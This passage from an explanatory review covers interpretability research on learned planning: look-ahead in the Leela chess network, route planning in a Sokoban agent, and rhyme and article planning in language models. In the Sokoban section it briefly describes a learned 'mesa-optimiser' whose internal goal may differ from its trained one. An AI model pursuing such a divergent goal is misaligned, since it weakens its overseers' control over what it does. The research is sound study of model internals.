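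Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that removing the direction found by the probe often harms the network's play, but that other changes of similar size do as much harm. The causal evidence therefore comes from the patching and attention experiments. In some puzzles, an intervention lowers the probability of the correct move from 50 or 60 per cent to about 10, while in others it has no effect. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always takes place, but that simpler cues often identify the move anyway.

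### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Probes could still read these moves, but less accurately the further ahead they were. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, though better than on a random network, and Cruz thinks that move is close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

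Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice belongs to a group labelled 112, because its first two moves land on one square and its third on another. L12H12 matters most in this group, while no single head has a strong effect in puzzles where all three moves land on different squares. Jenner and colleagues had similarly found that when the first two moves landed on different squares, cutting the special connection in L12H12 had less effect than cutting all the others. The head seems to specialise in lines where a player gives up a piece, the opponent captures it and the player follows up elsewhere.

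L12H12 keeps this specialisation in longer puzzles. It responds in much the same way when the sacrifice comes at the third move and the follow-up at the fifth, and Cruz suggests that it does so for the fifth and seventh moves as well. A separate head, L12H17, matters mainly in longer lines that do not end in checkmate. The network therefore reuses some of its machinery at different distances, which would be unexpected if it stored a separate memory for every combination. But the machinery depends heavily on the kind of combination, whereas a chess engine's search applies the same procedure to every position.

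### The objection that these are learned patterns

A critic of the original paper argued that these results are consistent with pattern recognition, if the patterns span several moves. A network could learn that sacrificing a knight on g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. At first it would recommend the sacrifice too often. With more training it would learn exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4, or when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would need information about h4 to apply its pattern, so patching h4 would damage its answer too.

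On this view, planning and recognition differ in how they generalise. If no training game had contained a bishop dropping back to block this mate, a pattern recogniser would miss the defence, but a program that steps through the moves would still find it.

The critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which differ from positions in ordinary games and which people usually solve by calculation. After removing problems with unusual rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move, 1,895 remained, and 1,274 of them were mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. The critic then looked for two signs of calculation:

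- Longer mates should be harder, since there is more to calculate. Leela in fact solved the deeper ones more often.
- The network should become confident once it has found a forced win. But its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40 per cent for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30 per cent for those it missed.

Even in the problems Leela solved, all of which were forced wins for White, its estimate of White's chance of winning fell to nearly zero when White was far enough behind in material. The critic concluded that Leela might combine patterns with occasional look-ahead, but that deliberate calculation could not explain a substantial part of its skill.

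Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. Leela may often have chosen the right first move because it looked natural, without calculating why it won, so its confidence would not have been expected to rise. The paper guards against such lucky guesses by filtering out puzzles where the tiny network also finds the move. Jenner still thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength.

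The result on depth is the weaker part of the critic's evidence. Composers of short problems have to put the surprise into the first move, as the critic acknowledged, so short mates may have stranger solutions. On ordinary Lichess mates, the newer Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues tested did worse as the mate got longer. The result on confidence is harder to dismiss, because a network that had calculated a forced mate should rate its chances of winning far above 40 per cent. But that result may not apply to the positions in the paper, where patching the third move's square also lowered the network's estimate of its chance of winning, so the evaluation depended on the future move.

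Jenner and the critic also disagreed about whether there is a boundary between recognition and planning. The critic expected a turning point in training, after which a network could discard much of its stored knowledge because a general procedure had replaced it. The critic doubted that Leela had reached this point. Jenner described a continuous range from a table of memorised positions to an exhaustive search without rules of thumb. A network could learn the h4 mate for those exact squares, then a pattern covering any rook mate along the edge of the board, then one covering any forced capture that opens a line. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns.

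As a sharper test, the critic proposed training a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but removing one type of combination from only the mate-prediction examples. If the network could still predict those mates, it would probably be using its knowledge of the moves to work out where they lead. Jenner thought the result would depend on how broad the missing type was and how much computation the two tasks shared.

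Another chess network provides mixed evidence on generalisation. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights and tested it on positions very unlike its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unfamiliar puzzles. In variants such as Fischer random chess, it adapted its strategy to some extent but played worse than programs that search.

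The objection does little to weaken the claim that the network looks ahead in the weak sense. If a pattern includes the rook's later move to h4, and that part of the pattern helps select the knight's move now, the network is using a representation of a future move to choose its current one. But the objection does cast doubt on whether the network finds that future move by a general procedure that would also work for combinations that were not in its training data.

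### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations after each layer directly into the part of the network that scores moves. This gave them a separate chess player for every layer. The players' Elo ratings rose quickly to about 1,000 by layer 5, slowly to 1,117 by layer 11, and then steeply to 2,268 for the complete network.

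In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 of them by applying Jenner's filters but selecting for this failure. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them, and the network chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent. About 46 per cent end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two.

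Some of these early solutions could be luck, since a weak player that likes checks and captures will sometimes find a sacrifice by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching again showed that the third move's square was important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, setting the single connection in L12H12 to zero cut the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

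Cutting the connection removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and that move still ranked first just before the last layer. Look-ahead therefore helped produce a fair share of the forgotten solutions, though other cues could account for many of the rest. In 63.4 per cent of all forgotten puzzles, the solution was still in first place after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step displaced it.

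To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used an old version of Stockfish to score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how its preferred moves would change these scores. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers gave more weight to protecting the king and limiting the opponent's threats.

They then steered the network against this preference by adding a direction to its layer 13 activations that reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Adding random directions helped much less.

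With steering, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the intervention did more than uncover answers the network had already found. It also made the network more aggressive, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The 71.7 per cent figure is strong evidence that a preference for safe moves causes many of the failures, but it probably overstates how many solutions the network had found and then discarded.

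The training method does not favour these safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues took the search that produces Leela's training targets and ran it on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. Positions like these were probably rare in the training games, where caution usually works, so the network plays cautiously even when it shouldn't. The solution often remains a close second. In the newer network, Miłosz and colleagues found that it ranked second in 71 per cent of failed puzzles. Their further training moved some of these solutions into first place, but none to which the network had originally given a probability below about 5 per cent.

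A system plans only if the consequences it predicts determine its choice. In the forgotten puzzles, the network represents a winning continuation, but a learned preference for safety determines its move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, its value estimate was higher for the correct move in 97 per cent of cases. In those cases, a program that looked one ply ahead and compared the two values would have chosen correctly.

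### Whether the network compares several futures

Jenner and colleagues looked for one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with others. Their results would fit a network that evaluates one promising line and plays a safe move instead if that line fails.

Cruz tested alternatives with 609 puzzles that have two roughly equal solutions, A and B. Leela gives each a probability of about 50 per cent. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the probability of A's first move, and the reverse was also true. This comes close to the test of planning in the invented two-move game, where changing the predicted outcome of one move should make the network choose the other. It shows that the network can process two continuations in the same pass and that both affect the choice. But the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so lowering B's automatically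 raises A's. Cruz also concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Jenner described to Filan a related test on positions with two routes to checkmate. After the researchers disrupted one route, the network still rated the position as winning. Disrupting both made the evaluation collapse by more than the two separate effects would suggest. A planner would behave this way, because one working route is enough to win. Jenner's team tried this on only a handful of positions and never turned it into a full experiment.

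*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines whether different candidate moves in a newer Leela network, BT4, depend on the same internal computations. The researchers broke the network's activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy rook covers this square". For each of the two most probable moves, they found the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. They measured the overlap between the two sets by dividing the number of shared features by the total number of distinct features. If the sets share 13 features, the overlap is 13 / 187, or about 7 per cent.

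The two moves' sets of features overlapped by 7.05 per cent on average, and by only 1.63 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move. In those confident positions, switching off a feature changed later features in the same move's set by 67.1 per cent on average, but those in the other move's set by only 1.8 per cent. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves in parallel, along largely separate pathways. Part of this separation comes from the design, since the network calculates each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends. The sets overlapped more, at 13.7 per cent, when both moves started from the same square.

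Scoring each move separately and choosing the highest score could be a simple form of planning, if each score reflected a prediction of what the move would lead to. One position in the paper shows that the network can be far from doing this reliably. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would find this move, but the network gives it a probability of only 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it gives a pawn capture. The network does take some relevant features into account. When the researchers copied the feature for "an enemy rook covers this square" onto h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3 per cent, as it should if a rook could recapture. But switching off the feature for White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the move's probability to 90.6 per cent.

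The largest gap in the evidence concerns the opponent's choices. Jenner's filter kept only puzzles with an obvious reply, and in Cruz's experiments, patching the opponent's squares had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the player's. Minimax requires comparing the opponent's possible answers to each move, and no experiment has yet shown Leela's network doing this within a forward pass.

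## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without being given a planner

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle, so a planner doesn't have to predict an opponent's replies. The player moves one square at a time around a grid with walls and tries to push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull them. In the experiments below, most levels have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares.

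An invented board with a single box, enclosed by an outer wall, shows why the game requires foresight:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | |
| **2** | agent | box | | wall |
| **3** | | | wall | wall |
| **4** | | | | target |

The agent can immediately push the box right to C2, which brings it one square closer to the target. But C2 has walls to its right and below it, so the box can never leave. To push it left or up, the agent would have to stand inside a wall. The solution is to walk around to B1, push the box down twice, walk to A4 and push it right twice, which takes eight moves. The first push down also brings the box one square closer, so a rule of always pushing boxes towards targets would favour both first pushes equally, even though one makes the puzzle unsolvable.

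### A network that updates its memory several times per move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a network could learn to solve Sokoban puzzles without a world model, a search program or a design that imitates one. The network, called the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory that stores a list of numbers for each square of the board. Each update combines a square's numbers with those of the squares around it. A channel is the same entry in every square's list, so it forms a map of the board with one number per square.

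The main version has three layers with 32 channels each. Before every move it runs all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. If f is one tick, x is the current board and s is the memory, then

s_new = f(f(f(s_old, x), x), x)

The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

The training was model-free. The agent received a reward of 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. Training made an action more likely when it led to more reward than the network's own value estimate.

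### What the agent's behaviour suggests

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with other networks on unseen levels. Three of them (I2A, ATreeC and VIN) have a built-in planning procedure. I2A, for example, uses a learned model to simulate possible futures.

| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
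| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM with a memory that isn't grid-shaped | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The DRC learned faster and ended up solving more levels than the networks with planning designs, although I2A's developers had reported 90 per cent under somewhat different training conditions. One reason for caution is that the ResNet, which has no memory between moves, solved 96 per cent of levels, nearly as many as the DRC. On the hardest set, a larger DRC solved 80 per cent of levels in less than 48 minutes of computing. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent, but took ten hours.

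The agent also performed well on levels unlike those it had trained on. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its performance fell by 3.5 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for I2A in an earlier experiment. Giving the agent extra time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start improved its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent, but did not help the LSTM without a grid-shaped memory.

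In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7 per cent from six extra steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. The gain therefore seems to come largely from avoiding hasty pushes that make a level unsolvable.

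### Walking in circles

Sometimes the agent walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of them beginning within the first five steps. They suspected that the agent had learned to do this because it gives the network more time to compute before an irreversible push.

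Several experiments support this. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps first, about 75 per cent of the early loops disappeared. They also replaced individual loops with standing still for the same number of steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then followed the same route as before for at least 30 steps, so it had gained little from the walking. Finally, they trained new agents that could choose to wait. The less they penalised waiting, the more often these agents waited, while the total time spent waiting or looping stayed roughly constant.

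Training therefore seems to have favoured delays that give the network more time to compute. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a loop performed poorly, so the network may not keep track of its own pacing. The pacing may instead be a learned response to activations that have not yet settled on a route.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Extra ticks can improve a network's performance even if it doesn't plan, so Bush and colleagues looked for direct evidence that the DRC forms plans, evaluates them and uses them to act, which are their three conditions for planning. Their agent solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels.

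To find out whether the agent forms plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction can be up, down, left, right or never. Together, the box predictions map the box's route. On the small board above, they should be "down" for B2 and B3, "right" for B4 and C4, and "never" everywhere else.

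The simplest probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. It has 160 weights and no information about the rest of the board, so it can't work out a route itself. These probes far outperformed identical ones that received the raw board. The correct answer for most squares is "never", so Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1, which weights the five answers equally and so doesn't reward always guessing the most common one. In the 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements up to 50 steps ahead.

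The network's plan specifies what will happen at each square, and the network works out the order as it goes. It doesn't seem to store the plan as a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action up to ten steps later, and these did only slightly better than probes that received the raw board.

### Watching the plan change

Evaluation is harder to demonstrate. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied their probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. Pictures of the decoded plans show several routes growing at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until they meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search.

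The decoded plans also change when a route won't work. In one level, the network first plans to push a box down a short corridor, which would block the way to another box. A few ticks later, it plans a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, it assigns two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them. If the researchers add a wall across a planned route, the network plans a new one. But when they remove a wall and open a shorter route, it sometimes keeps the longer one. These are selected examples, mostly from handmade levels, so they don't show how often the network corrects itself.

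A more systematic test used 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. In each level, one box stands beside a target at the corridor's entrance, and another box and target are at the far end. The obvious first push puts the nearer box on its target but seals the corridor. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor, but it needed three to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor.

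Any network that passes information from square to square would need more steps for a longer corridor. Better evidence for planning comes from the probe, which shows the planned path growing backward from the far end during those steps. When the path reaches the entrance, the planned first push changes.

Taufeeque and colleagues connect these changes to the pacing. They compared steps inside a loop with steps at the same point in other episodes. The decoded plan was worse at the start of a loop (an F1 score of 51 per cent, compared with 68), but it improved faster during the loop, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60.

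### Making the agent take the longer route

The third condition requires that the plan affect what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They steered the network by adding to its memory the directions that the probes had found. They added the direction for "never" on every square of the short route, and the direction for travel along the long route at its start. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

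The experiment used 200 levels in which the agent could take either of two routes and 200 in which it could push a box along either of two routes. A control experiment repeated the procedure with directions from untrained probes.

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random directions | Box's route | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
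| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often on average, but their results varied greatly between probes. The trained directions worked much more reliably for the agent's own route. The result for boxes in the first layer is the weakest in the table.

The researchers used other levels to test whether a better plan could replace thinking time. The agent solved none of 200 such levels unless it first stood still. When the researchers inserted part of the correct plan into its memory, it solved some of them immediately.

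Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the planned direction of a box on a single square in ordinary hard levels, and the agent followed the new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. It tended not to follow edits that would have led to an obvious dead end. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted an edit as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without causing such a dead end. When the editing stopped, the agent often went back to a better route. These results suggest that the rest of the agent's memory can override a bad edit, although edits may also have failed because they contradicted the plan on neighbouring squares.

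### How the network builds and rejects a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain much of the process at the level of individual weights. They could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 memory channels, 59 record future movement. A "box right" channel, for example, has high values on squares from which the agent will push a box right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

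To test these labels, the researchers erased what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute their values from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they erased a random 37 of the 59.

The network extends routes using kernels, small grids of weights that determine how a square's value depends on the values around it. If a box can be pushed right from one square, a forward kernel raises the "box right" value of the next square to the right. A backward kernel does the reverse, starting from the target. Other kernels let a route turn by linking a push in one direction to a push in another, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue straight. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along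 the route.

A simplified calculation on the small board shows how this works. It follows two routes, one going down from B2 and B3, then right from B4 and C4 to the target, and the other going right from B2 and C2 into the wall at D2. The two possible pushes at the box start with a value of 1, as does the push from C4 that reaches the target. The wall has a fixed value of −2, and everything else starts at 0. In each round, a push's new value is its starting value plus half the sum of its neighbours' previous values along the route. The numbers are invented, and the real network has many more channels.

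| Round | Down from B2 | Down from B3 | Right from B4 | Right from C4 | Right from B2 | Right from C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.75 | −0.63 |

In the second round, for example, the value of "right from B2" becomes 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75, because the wall's negative value has passed back through C2. In the third round, the target's positive value reaches B2 from the other side, and "down" now has a value of 1.38, compared with 0.75 for "right".

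The network then applies a winner-takes-all mechanism, in which each direction's value on a square suppresses the others. On the small board, "down" would suppress "right", and the agent would walk to B1 to make the first push. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this mechanism on a level with two equally good routes. The network normally settles on one within a few ticks, but when they removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

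### Whether this counts as planning

The two Taufeeque papers differ in emphasis. In 2024 the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by comparing several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no separate value for each plan and no sign that the DRC held several plans at once. The number of thinking steps a level needed also had little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it.

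The 2025 paper supplies some of the missing evidence. Competing routes exist at the same time, and the strength of their activations determines which one is chosen. The paper compares this strength to a value estimate because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the choice depends on it.

The researchers' best test of evaluation uses a larger level in which a route growing backward from the target runs into a wall. Normally, the negative value at the wall weakens that route and another replaces it. When they made the value positive, the network kept the first route and planned to push the box straight through the wall. This resembles the test of planning proposed for the invented two-move game. They then repeated the change in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had collapsed next to a negative value. The change prevented the collapse in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term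 channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

The network therefore forms alternatives, represents where pushes lead and uses the results to choose between them, which is enough to count as planning. But it evaluates routes crudely. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a level with a 13-step route and a 7-step route, and started its memory with both routes complete except for the last two squares. The network chose the longer route because that route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter was missing two, it chose the shorter. It usually finds short routes because they connect sooner, and it doesn't seem to count their steps.

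The training reward penalises every step, whereas the agent prefers routes that connect. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The idea matters for AI safety because such a system's goal may differ from the one it was trained on. The difference is harmless here, and "goal" may be a strong word for the agent's preference.

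### How much the grid contributes

Critics of the chess results doubted that Leela had a general procedure for looking ahead. The DRC has one, but its design makes one much easier to learn. Its memory has a place for every square, and it applies the same kernels everywhere, so a rule for extending a route by one square works across the whole board. Sokoban suits this design because a push affects only neighbouring squares. A language model that reads a level as a string of symbols lacks this advantage.

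After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the network that requires a fixed board size, the agent could use the same procedure to solve some levels with three to four times the area of its training boards. It failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, however much extra time it had, because activations fade as a route gets longer, according to the 2025 analysis. Increasing the weights that maintain and extend routes by 20 per cent let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, which is strong evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism.

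The researchers can't yet explain some of the agent's behavior. It sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan, and moving an obstacle slightly can change its route for no apparent reason. In one simple level, it tries forever to put two boxes onto the same target.

Four more DRCs, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels. Bush and colleagues also found plans in DRCs with different numbers of layers and ticks per move. One with nine layers and one tick gained 5.3 per cent on medium-difficulty levels from extra steps, while one with one layer and nine ticks gained only 0.8 per cent.

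Repeated ticks aren't essential either. Both groups found plans in ResNets, which keep no memory from one move to the next. In the ResNet that Bush and colleagues trained, the map of box pushes improved until about the tenth layer and the map of the agent's own movements until about the sixteenth, which suggests that the network plans where the boxes should go before it plans how the agent will reach them. Successive layers seem to serve some of the same function as successive ticks in the DRC. But a ResNet also processes the board as a grid, so these results don't show whether learned planning depends on the grid design.

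Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a DRC plans in a small version of Pac-Man, which is also played on a grid. They leave open whether a network without a grid-shaped memory could learn to plan in an environment that has no grid.

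## Language models that choose a rhyme before they reach it

A language model's basic training rewards it only for predicting the next token in a sequence. Yet it can write a rhyming couplet, in which the second line has to make sense and end with the right sound. The model could write that line word by word and look for a rhyme when it gets to the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

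### How next-word training can reward preparation

At each position in a text, a transformer computes activations, and computations at later positions can use them. Training adds up the prediction errors at all positions and changes the weights to reduce the total. If a computation at the fifth word doesn't help predict the sixth but improves the prediction of the twelfth, training will still strengthen it, because the total includes the error at the twelfth word.

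*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's activations might contain information about later words. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something for later use that doesn't help with the next token. The other, breadcrumbs, is that the information most useful for the next token also happens to be useful later. To measure pre-caching, the researchers trained "myopic" models without adjusting the computation at earlier positions to reduce errors at later ones. These models can still use information from earlier positions, but training never rewards them for storing it there for later use.

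The first experiment used a task that is hard without preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers x. Usually it only has to repeat the current number, but 30 per cent of the time it has to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this if it computes one sine at each position, but it has difficulty computing ten at once. The normally trained network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

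Preparation mattered much less in ordinary text. A normally trained model with GPT-2's design (124 million weights) had an average prediction error of 3.28, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 3.8 per cent. A myopic model had an error of 3.40 (3.3 per cent), and a version that could use only the current token had an error of 5.33 (0.5 per cent). Most of the benefit of earlier words therefore came from breadcrumbs. However, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion weights, so GPT-2 is a poor guide to the much larger models in use today.

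### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence that a language model chooses a word well in advance comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers trained a second network to approximate Haiku's computations with 30 million features, and then traced which features activated which others. They expected to find that Haiku improvised the rhyme at the end of the line. Instead, they found this sequence:

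1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "it" become active.
2. At the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line, those features activate others for the words "rabbit" and "habit".
3. As Haiku writes the line, the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which favour the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features raise the probability of "rabbit".

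To check this, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with its last word. They also suppressed both candidates and inserted a feature for "green" at each token in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the last word.

In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model Haiku ended the next line with that word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". That line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so the inserted goal overrode the rhyme.

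The 70 per cent measures how often an artificial goal controlled the line, not how often Haiku sets such a goal by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their 30 million features missed some plans. They also warn that their published examples are successes, and that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

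Anthropic researchers later repeated the experiment on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then turned the edit into a change in the model's activations. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat", and the steering worked only about half the time.

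### "An accountant" and a strict definition

A probe might read "rabbit" from the activations at the line break even if the model never used that information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its later outputs easily, but counting requires no plan. They therefore say that a model engages in latent planning only if it represents a future word or concept and that representation does two things:

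- Forward planning: it causes the model to produce the word at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: it causes the model to produce words in between that fit the planned one.

Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to produce "an" first, and the right article depends on a noun that it hasn't written yet. Suppose it considers three nouns, with these invented probabilities:

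| Noun | Probability | Article |
|---|---|---|
| accountant | 70% | an |
| bookkeeper | 20% | a |
| auditor | 10% | an |

The model should give "an" a probability of 80 per cent, which is 70 for "accountant" plus 10 for "auditor". If a researcher removes "accountant" and the other two nouns keep their proportions, "bookkeeper" rises to 67 per cent and "auditor" to 33. The probability of "an" then falls to 33 per cent, and the model writes "a". The representation of "accountant" therefore meets both conditions, since it leads to the noun and to the article before it.

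By contrast, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". Removing that representation might prevent it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would say "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

The article example also shows that planning in this sense doesn't require pre-caching. Taking the upcoming noun into account helps a model predict the article, which is the next token, so even myopic training would reward it.

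Hanna and Ameisen tested such sentences on five models of the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All five nearly always produced "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never produced "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right.

The researchers then found features for the planned noun. Setting these to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in sentences where the model had failed. Boosting random features didn't help. Cases where "a" was correct hardly changed, presumably because "a" is the more common article and the model produces it by default.

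Hanna and Ameisen argue against the idea that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. They point out that models use a similar mechanism to choose between "is" and "are" in a puzzle about how many dogs remain, where the answer is "there is 1". A model is much less likely to store that phrase as one unit.

The planned word in these tests was only two tokens away. In couplets, where it is typically much further off, the same models planned far less. The larger ones showed little sign of a goal when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "this line of poetry is almost over" became active and led the model to retrieve the sound at the end of the first line. Some circuits in the 14-billion-parameter model contained features for a specific word a little earlier, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". These could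 help it prepare a short phrase, but they appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning emerges late because it is hard to learn. A model has to learn both to choose a goal and to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. Ordinary training also reduces the pressure to learn planning, because if the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before the model has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs and has to continue from its mistakes, which may encourage planning more.

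### The same test on other models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. It continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Haiku's line. But features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Before that, the researchers found no feature that both pointed to "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, so they concluded that the model improvised.

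The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer programs. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 simple programming tasks that the model had solved, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. Their method gave no clear answer for the other 36. One task was to arrange digits into the largest possible number. As the model wrote the first word of its solution, features for the later word "sort" were already active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different program that never sorted the digits and gave wrong answers.

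Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more sweeping conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in the smallest models they tested. They used no features, only averages. To steer a model from an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, they calculated

v = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines)

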